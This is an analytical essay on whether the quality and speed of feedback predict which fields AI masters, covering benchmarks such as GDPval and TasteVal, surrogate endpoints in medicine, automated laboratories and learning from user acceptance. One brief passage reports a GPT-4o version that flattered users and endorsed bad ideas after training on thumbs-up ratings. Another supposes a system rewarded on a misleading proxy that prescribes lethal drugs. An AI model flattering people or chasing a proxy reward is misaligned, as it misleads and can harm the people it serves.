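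Some problems need an idea that isn't a combination of practised skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised a model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Later systems can produce new mathematics, as they showed by settling famous conjectures in 2026, but the laboratories haven't published enough to show how much of that ability came from RL.

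### Transfer or hidden direct training?

When a new commercial model gives better medical or legal advice, its developer may have trained it specifically to give such advice. Developers can buy rubrics from doctors and lawyers, and they have turned office work into scored training tasks. A model can also improve because its pretraining text changed, as Karpathy believes happened with GPT-4's chess. Improvement in a field with no built-in way to check answers is therefore not evidence of transfer unless the developer shows that it left the field out of training.

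A laboratory could run that experiment. It would choose a field, such as hospital management, and keep it out of all training after pretraining, including example answers, rubrics and tasks bought from outside firms. It would then train four copies of the same model:

1. The first learns only to give clear, complete answers, so that a change in format can't pass for transfer.
2. The second learns the same and then practises mathematics and code.
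3. The third learns the same and then practises hospital management, with expert rubrics as the reward.
4. The fourth does the second copy's practice, followed by the third's.

Experts would compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote which. The amount of transfer would be the second copy's gain over the first, divided by the third copy's gain over the first. If the experts preferred the second copy's answers to the first's 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons would be enough to distinguish that from chance. Some answers should also be predictions about real hospitals that can't be checked until later, because expert opinion is only a substitute for results.

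The laboratory would then repeat the test with ten and a hundred times as much mathematics and code. Ord's hypothesis implies that the second copy's gain would soon level off, as it did for Yin and colleagues. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation to uncheckable tasks, so he should expect the gain to keep growing.

The fourth copy matters because practising mathematics might reduce the feedback needed to learn hospital management, even if it doesn't teach it directly. Yin and colleagues tried something similar with chat. A copy that practised mathematics and then chat scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, about the same as a copy that practised only chat, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, 12 points worse than the chat-only copy. Practising mathematics first gave that small model no clear advantage in learning chat.

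## Does the quality of feedback predict which fields AI has mastered?

Wei and Karpathy arrived at their claim by looking at fields where AI had already succeeded, so those successes can't also serve as its test. A fairer test scores each field's feedback by a fixed rule, then looks at how well AI does there. One simple rule gives a field a point for each of these:

- a result arrives within an hour, or records of past results let a system skip the wait;
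- the result follows the quality of the attempt closely;
- a machine can judge the result without a person;
- one scored attempt costs less than a dollar.

If feedback decides where AI advances, it should be strongest in fields with four points and weakest in fields with none.

| Field | Points | AI in late 2026 | Matches the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | 4 | Far stronger than any person | Yes |
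| Mathematical proof | 4 | Settles famous open conjectures | Yes |
| Code that has to pass tests | 4 | Can finish a week of a person's work | Yes |
| Weather forecasts | 4 | Beats physics-based forecasts on most measures | Yes |
| Elliptic curves of high rank | 4 | Raised the record only from 29 to 32 | No, slower |
| Political forecasts | 3 | Level with professional forecasters | Unclear |
| Tax advice | 3 | Can answer the client's question and miss a bigger issue | Unclear |
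| Translation between major languages | 2 | Good enough to cost translators work | No, faster |
| Images | 2 | Among the first uses of AI to spread widely | No, faster |
| Persuasive writing | 1 | Good enough to cost copywriters work | No, faster |
| Code that maintainers accept | 0 | Scores 49% at best on FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes |
| Office documents and analyses | 0 | Matches or beats professionals on about 85% of test tasks | No, faster |
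| Medical advice | 0 | Outscores physicians on physicians' criteria, with unknown effects on patients | Unclear |

The points are rough judgements, and anyone awarding them in 2026 already knows how these fields turned out. A different list of fields would also give a different tally. Still, AI did better than the feedback suggests in four fields and worse in only one. That field was elliptic curves, where AI fell short because checking a curve doesn't show how to find a better one. Good feedback has usually been enough for AI to do very well, but poor feedback hasn't stopped it from making progress.

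Uneven standards may explain part of this. AI gets credit in mathematics for settling questions that experts could not, but in translation for work good enough that some customers stop hiring human translators.

Tax advice can look easier to check than it is. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on realistic tax records, a client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. One agent correctly concluded that she would qualify on either date. It didn't mention that she had moved out in August 2024 and would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale falls through. The agent would have received full marks if graded only on the question she asked.

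### Benchmarks exist where grading is easy

Most of the evidence in the table comes from benchmarks, and as Wei acknowledges, nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. Suppose there are 100 fields, 50 with good feedback and benchmarks and 50 with neither, and AI does well in 40 of the first 50. The claim holds only if AI does well in fewer than 40 of the other 50, but nobody has measured that. If AI also did well in 40 of those, feedback would have made no difference, and the published record would look the same.

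The same selection happens within each field. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work that defines a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law more than the skills needed to practise it. A benchmark can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests into the right area of law. Preparing a court filing has no single correct answer because lawyers reasonably disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more.

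*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to occupations in the American labour market. It found that AI agent development centres on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used 29 benchmarks and counted a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions resembled it. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 occupations in healthcare practice. About 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor, which builds benchmarks itself, calls these results provisional because a longer list of benchmarks would cover more.

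Benchmark makers also retire tests that models have solved and write new ones that models fail, which can make AI look weak even at checkable work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November on which the best model scored 12%, although its 11 domains include software engineering and cybersecurity. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% in July on a University of California, Berkeley test covering more than 50 industries. But the best score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* for banking, law and consulting agents was 75.5%. These differences reflect the choice of tasks at least as much as the quality of feedback in each field. Comparing fields within one benchmark that uses the same kind of grading throughout is more informative.

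### GDPval: experts compare AI with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, which were chosen without regard to how easy their work is to grade. They are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, with the spreadsheets, drawings or recordings that the job required. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared an AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie.

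This feedback is slow and noisy. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and each comparison took more than an hour. Yet models improved quickly. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the win-or-tie rates were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 2025 results by profession partly fit the claim. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models usually beat people at software development and did worse at work that depended on relationships, judgement or understanding what people imply. But the strongest models also nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, where few documents can be checked exactly. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their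 win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Some of these wins may be superficial. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layouts swayed the graders, since models lagged well behind people on plain text, where formatting doesn't help. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data or conversation. That work tends to have the worst feedback, so GDPval favours checkable work, though much less than most benchmarks do. Each task also comes with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the client needed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a newer set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations and longer jobs with more source files, but it reports no model scores on them.

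### Does copying explain the exceptions?

Yang (2026) points out in *LLM’s Verification Problem* that to check a translated paragraph properly, you would have to translate it yourself. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program, and they list translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

The obvious explanation for AI's skill at translating, captioning photographs and writing advertisements is that models learn by copying. The internet contains vast numbers of examples, and a model that learns to predict them learns to produce similar ones. This would also explain why models struggle with rare languages, as Wei has noted. A bilingual reader can check an Icelandic translation as easily as a French one, but much less Icelandic text exists. The comparison isn't perfect, because rare languages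 also have fewer bilingual readers to correct the model.

If AI improves mainly by copying examples, it should get about as good as those examples and then slow down. DeepMind's StarCraft program fits this pattern, since it had to play for wins to get far beyond what it had learned from recorded games.

The points in the table understate the feedback available for images and persuasive writing. The audience's reaction to an illustration or an advertisement is the result itself, and it takes seconds, so developers can collect many reactions and train a reward model on them. In medicine, by contrast, a patient's immediate approval of some advice is weak evidence that it will work. Counting people's approval as verification supports part of the claim, but it also makes the claim less informative, because very few fields lack that kind of verification.

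Neither explanation fully accounts for the gains on GDPval, whose tasks often depend on files that no model has seen before. Those gains could come from rubrics and learned judges, from general skills that carry over from code, or from better pretraining.

### Text, money, tolerance for errors and the physical world

The amount of available text can't explain AI's mastery of Go, which AlphaZero learned without human games, or of weather forecasting, which GraphCast learned from measurements. Text matters most in fields where AI has reached ordinary human competence. To separate the effect of text from that of feedback, we need jobs where the two predict different results.

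Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their ranking of how easily AI could learn each job through reinforcement learning with an older index of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Air traffic controllers, railroad conductors and power plant operators scored high for reinforcement learning and low for exposure to language models, because sensors give them immediate results and the work involves little writing. Among largely digital jobs, writers, editors and physicists showed the reverse. Over the next few years, AI should improve faster at the first group of jobs if feedback matters more, and at the second if text does. The copywriters' lost work is early evidence for text. Slow adoption in control rooms would be weak evidence against feedback, since safety rules would delay it however good the systems were.

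The ranking also has faults. Mental health counsellors ranked slightly above the median, although the scoring guide uses the results of psychotherapy as its example of something professionals dispute. The index averages eight features, so a job can score well on tools and tangible output even when its results are very hard to judge.

Commercial attention is harder to separate from feedback, because companies prefer to build training tasks that they can grade. Mercor found that benchmarks cover many of a lawyer's tasks but almost none of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, who are about as exposed to AI. Clerical work is often easier to check, so commercial interest seems to have determined which jobs got benchmarks. Office and administrative jobs averaged 53 on the reinforcement learning index and computing jobs 56. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* puts the share of tasks that language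 models could in theory speed up at 90% for office jobs and 94% for computing jobs. Yet Mercor's benchmarks cover 21 of 51 office occupations, against 29 of 36 in computing. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's research in December 2026 found that technical departments lead the adoption of its strongest models. Since office and computing jobs have similar feedback and exposure, commercial attention is a plausible cause of the difference. However, programmers can also test a model's output more easily than many clerks can.

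GDPval's sector results suggest the opposite. Models came close to parity in government work, which Kan and colleagues left out of GDPx because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from other sectors.

A field's tolerance for errors affects both how AI learns and whether people use it. About 3% of GPT-5's losing answers on GDPval, or fewer than one in fifty of all its answers, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That rate might be acceptable for slide decks but not for hospital prescriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how a low tolerance for errors slows development. The cars improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, as AlphaZero improved by playing, but safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Errors that hurt people raise the cost per attempt, so error tolerance is partly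 a matter of feedback quality. It becomes a separate cause when AI is already competent and people still decline to use it.

The divide between digital and physical work may be the most serious rival explanation, because it is simple and accounts for much of the pattern. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave a score of zero to every task that needs a body, which was 44% of all tasks. Across all jobs, their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the main version of the older index, but the correlation fell to 0.38 when they dropped the physical tasks. Much of the apparent agreement about which jobs AI can do therefore comes from both indexes putting physical work at the bottom. Wei reasonably regards physical work as a case of slow iteration, but robots may also lag because they need better hands or sensors. Testing robots on a physical skill that has an accurate, easy-to-run simulator would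 help to separate these two explanations. If they still learned it slowly, feedback would not be the main obstacle.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model that includes several of these causes. In the model, automating a task depends on data about it, which people and machines produce by doing the task. Data from one task can also help with similar ones. Verifiable results make the data more useful, so feedback is one of several factors. Automation can be surprisingly slow, leaving many tasks to people for a long time, but any amount of spillover between tasks is enough to automate everything eventually. The model is theoretical, so it shows only that such a pattern is possible.

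### The cost of checking finished work

Feedback matters again after training, when somebody has to decide whether to trust a piece of work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that verifying AI's work will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the output depends on human attention and on how long results take, so they expect it to fall much more slowly. Each cost can be high or low, which gives four kinds of work.

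| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A short program that its user can run belongs in the safe zone. Finding one number in each of a million untidy PDF files, a job Yang describes, fits the risk zone. A model can do it, but checking every answer means opening every file. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for such work anyway, because each company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge them in seconds.

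GDPval's figures show how strongly checking limits the benefit. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time, apart from the few minutes the model takes, is

109 + (1 − w) × 404

minutes, where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. The model has to succeed more than 27% of the time to save any time at all. GPT-5, with a success rate of 39%, worked about 90 times as fast as a person but made the expert only 1.1 times as fast. At 85%, the expert would be 2.4 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

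People can reorganise human checking, although Catalini and colleagues treat its slowness as a biological fact. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to speed up as they get used to a model's work. A company also doesn't have to check everything. It could open 400 randomly chosen PDFs and estimate the error rate among the million to within about five percentage points, though it wouldn't learn which of the other answers were wrong.

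Catalini and colleagues warn that using one model to check another's work can create false confidence, because models tend to share blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that the danger depends on the task. Checking by models helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems, where they were better at recognising a right answer than at finding one. It helped less on tasks such as recalling facts, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering.

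Small differences in the ability to check could also have large effects. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to hand to AI and how carefully to check the result. At certain points in the model, a tiny difference in checking skill leads to completely different behaviour. Reliable checkers get better results with AI, while others delegate too much and check too little, even though this is sensible from their own point of view. If whole professions behave this way, two that are almost equally checkable could end up using AI very differently.

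Employment figures don't yet confirm that AI replaces checkable work first. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rated 19,265 job tasks by how much they involve carrying out work (execution) and how much they involve judging it. Between 2022 and 2025, jobs heavy in execution shrank faster in industries where more firms had used AI in 2017. But the pattern disappeared under another measure of AI adoption, and the data couldn't distinguish AI use from the use of other software.

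### Is it a law?

In this evidence, AI's performance is not proportional to the quality of feedback. AI does very well in one of the fields with zero points and only moderately well in another. Even with an agreed unit of verifiability, its effect would be hard to isolate. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings, a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across their eight features. Jobs with verifiable results also tend to have good simulators and frequent feedback, so the ratings can't show which of these explains AI's progress.

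The claim that the quality of feedback predicts which fields AI has mastered is partly true by definition. Without some way of judging success, nobody can show that AI has mastered a field, so a field with no agreed standard can't be counted as mastered, however good AI becomes at it. The claim also becomes harder to refute when its defenders stretch "verifiable" to cover predicting the next word or pleasing an audience.

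The remaining empirical claim is that if two kinds of work are otherwise alike, AI should improve faster at the one with better feedback. Software offers the closest comparison, because code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept come from the same laboratories, training text and digital environment. Comparing success rates proves little, because maintainers require more than passing tests. Comparing rates of improvement is a better test, but METR's estimate that maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than test success is too uncertain to settle the matter.

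The quality of feedback explains how AI surpasses people better than it explains how AI catches up with them. AI can come close to human skill by copying wherever there are enough examples. Its clearest leads over the best people are in games and some areas of mathematics, where the result doesn't depend on opinion. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that the same applies to jobs, where verifiable rewards can enable a system to outperform the best current workers. Some of this is also a matter of definition, because nobody could prove that an AI poet was better than every human one, even if it were. Wei's law is best read as a tendency, and the evidence for it is strongest where good feedback takes AI beyond the human examples it learned from.

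## Can the wait itself be shortened?

Slow feedback can sometimes be sped up. A doctor can test a patient's blood instead of waiting to see whether the patient survives, a robot can run experiments overnight, and a company can see within seconds how customers react. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that learning from the real world can ever be as fast as AlphaZero's training.

### Why real-world practice grows slowly

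In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, such as language models, from the applications people build with them. Better methods make many applications easier to build, but they help much less where nobody can simulate the task well and mistakes have serious consequences. Their main example is self-driving cars, where safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

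Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the size of the problem in 2016. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had a death rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−r × m)

At the American rate, that chance falls to 5% after about 275 million miles. A company would therefore need to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would take about six and a half weeks, but the company would have to put them all on the road before it knew they were safe.

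Narayanan and Kapoor think that even mistakes in booking travel or serving customers are serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one, and privacy rules may prevent it from combining what it learns. They see hard limits where AI would have to discover something new about people or institutions, for example by testing drugs or trying out economic policies. Such experiments can harm society, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in their number.

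Serious mistakes are less of a barrier for AI travel agents than for self-driving cars, because a developer can build a copy of a booking site for a model to practise on. Nobody can do the same for a new drug, because a simulated patient responds only in ways its makers already understand.

### Early signs in place of final results

Medicine's usual way to shorten the wait is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. This worked for HIV. Untreated infection takes about ten years on average to develop into AIDS, so trials that waited for illness and death were slow. In the 1990s researchers established that the amount of virus in a patient's blood predicted illness, and that drugs that lowered it delayed illness. American regulators came to accept this measurement, taken 24 weeks into a trial, as grounds for early approval. Researchers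 can run 21 trials of that length in a row in a decade, compared with five two-year trials.

For example, doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because people who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

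The drugs reduced the extra beats, but they also caused other, fatal disturbances in heart rhythm. An AI system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs, and its reward would have risen as more patients died. Records of patients who hadn't taken the drugs couldn't have revealed the danger.

Researchers therefore need some slow trials that measure both the early sign and the final outcome before they can trust a surrogate. They save time later, when they test similar treatments. That saving is least certain for drugs that work in a new way, which are often the ones people most hope AI will find.

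The sign also has to be available before anyone needs it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and a warning is of little help to a doctor who has already done that.

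### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can shorten the part of an experiment that depends on human hands and working hours. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways to make protein outside living cells. The model designed chemical mixtures, robots prepared them, and instruments measured how much protein each one made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next set. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%.

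That experiment suited automation unusually well. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure it, and the robots could test thousands of mixtures side by side. Six rounds were enough because GPT-5 started with a good deal of information about the chemistry and the task was to improve a working recipe.

A faster laboratory also needs accurate measurements. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-rays, and software chooses a new recipe when one fails. In 2023 its developers reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target materials. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and argued that none of the materials was new and that the automated analysis had often mistaken known compounds for new ones. If so, the laboratory's verifier was giving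 false positives, and running the laboratory faster would have produced more of them.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, who develops automated research systems at Stanford, tells Hall about other limits. Most experiments that robots can do are in chemistry, work with animals is much harder, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Biology also has delays that robots can't remove. A laboratory can start a thousand cell cultures at once, but it can't make the cells divide faster, and a study of ageing in mice takes as long as the mice live.

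### Learning from what users accept

Software companies can get feedback from customers almost immediately. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. In September 2025 the company described how it uses these reactions in reinforcement learning. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average reward is

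0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so it could release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next update in one and a half to two hours. At that pace, a thousand rounds would take two to three months. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

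Acceptance is a good measure when users can see a suggestion's faults at once, but a poor one when the faults appear later or when people like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that the ratings had probably weakened other rewards that had kept flattery in check.

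A company can get a better signal by waiting longer. It could reward a suggestion only if the code was still in use a month later, which would catch many mistakes that a busy programmer misses. But a thousand month-long rounds of feedback would take 83 years, so the company would have to learn mostly from quick reactions and use the slower signal for occasional corrections.

### AI research: quick results, scarce computing

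AI research falls between software and medicine in how long researchers wait for results. Many experiments involve training a model and scoring it, which takes hours or days and needs no patients. But each experiment occupies expensive chips, and nobody can fully test an idea for a very large model without training one. A researcher who chooses experiments well can learn more from the same chips.

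*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that skill in AI systems and people. Its eight open-ended tasks include choosing pretraining data for a small language model. The AI system or person being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, an advanced chip. The experiments run one after another, so the benchmark measures how much a researcher learns from each round. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each task.

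The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

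The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly. It has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent gain is mostly in reaching a good result sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no entirely new idea in either the models' experiments or the experts' submissions. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that.

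The benchmark gives better feedback than a working researcher gets, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to check, and scoring usually took under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 had to build its own measure of progress, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but its direction fits the idea that some of the models' skill depends on a clear score.

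Anyone who can confidently predict an experiment's result can avoid the wait by not running it. The researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They estimated that the best models had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible, given the randomness of the results. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

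In the same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

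Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help has mostly offset the growing difficulty of further progress. But an interview is weaker evidence than an internal assessment, and neither gives outsiders enough data to measure the effect.

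The *TasteVal* result doesn't contradict Google's finding either. Claude Opus 4.8, released earlier in 2026, had a multiplier of only 0.84, so models overtook the best experts on these tasks only recently. Laboratories also have to decide which problems to work on and how to divide thousands of chips among teams, and the benchmark measures neither. Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Choosing better experiments within a popular approach wouldn't fix that.

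### More ideas than anyone can test

In other sciences, AI has sped up the work that comes before an experiment. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that took hours to do the reading and planning that usually take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but researchers still have to find out whether it works in patients.

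Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for this shift in a survey of 637 American and British scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

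Checking AI's output also takes time. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, who helped lead the survey, pointed out in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that researchers in computational fields can test an idea entirely on a computer. Scientists in the health and life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, because to check a prediction about a protein they have to make the protein and test it.

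These answers suggest that testing is becoming the limit, but they're weak evidence of how much it holds back discovery. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. It relied on their own estimates and didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. A long backlog is harmless if most of its ideas are poor, and it's even useful if it lets a laboratory choose better experiments.

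### Do better choices make up for slow results?

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may need far fewer slow results than people do. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* makes this argument for AI research, where a model that picks the right experiment can learn more from less computing. The same reasoning applies to medicine. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds and a company tests candidates one at a time in two-year trials, it will wait 20 years on average for a success. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval. If AI could raise the company's success rate by that factor, the average wait would fall to under eight years.

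Better drugs would also shorten each trial. Amodei argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because they test drugs that barely work. Distinguishing a 55% cure rate from a 50% one takes about 1,560 patients per group, while distinguishing 90% from 50% takes about 17. Pfizer and BioNTech's large COVID-19 vaccine trial began in late July 2020 and had clearly shown by November that the vaccine worked. Of its 170 cases, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

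Much valuable work doesn't depend on slow outcomes. Companies can test software and engineers can simulate many designs without waiting years. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) used 207,000 Claude sessions and an economic model of science to estimate how much AI could increase research output. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise as much as 15 or 16 times if AI automated every stage that isn't physical. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

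A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's position has a good answer to each part of this reply. Better choices reduce the number of slow experiments, but the project still has to run at least one. If a project spends 40% of its time on desk work and 60% on experiments, eliminating the desk work makes it only 1.67 times as fast. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares speeding up scientific production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. The company in the drug example could also have tested ten candidates at once and waited two years. For a company that can afford this, better choices mainly save money.

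Learning to choose well also takes feedback. Models have become good at choosing AI experiments that return a score within minutes. To become equally good at choosing drugs, they would need data on which drugs worked, which comes from trials. Old trials supply some of it, as does genetics, but old trials are least informative about treatments unlike any already tried.

Strong effects shorten only part of the wait. The vaccine trial quickly showed that the vaccine prevented disease, but it couldn't show how long protection would last. About 21,700 people in the trial received the vaccine, so a side effect that affects one person in 50,000 had only about a 35% chance of appearing at all. Regulators learned of a rare heart inflammation after millions of people had been vaccinated.

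Narayanan and Kapoor expect work with quick feedback to lose value once machines can do it cheaply, and people to move to the work that remains. If so, tasks with slow feedback would make up a growing share of the economy's most valuable work. The gains from fast fields could still be large. Cheaper software and mathematics would benefit everyone who uses them, and better software for simulating molecules would help chemists choose which ones to make. But the chemists would still have to make them, and even a drug that AI chose correctly on the first try would need a trial long enough to show its effects on people.
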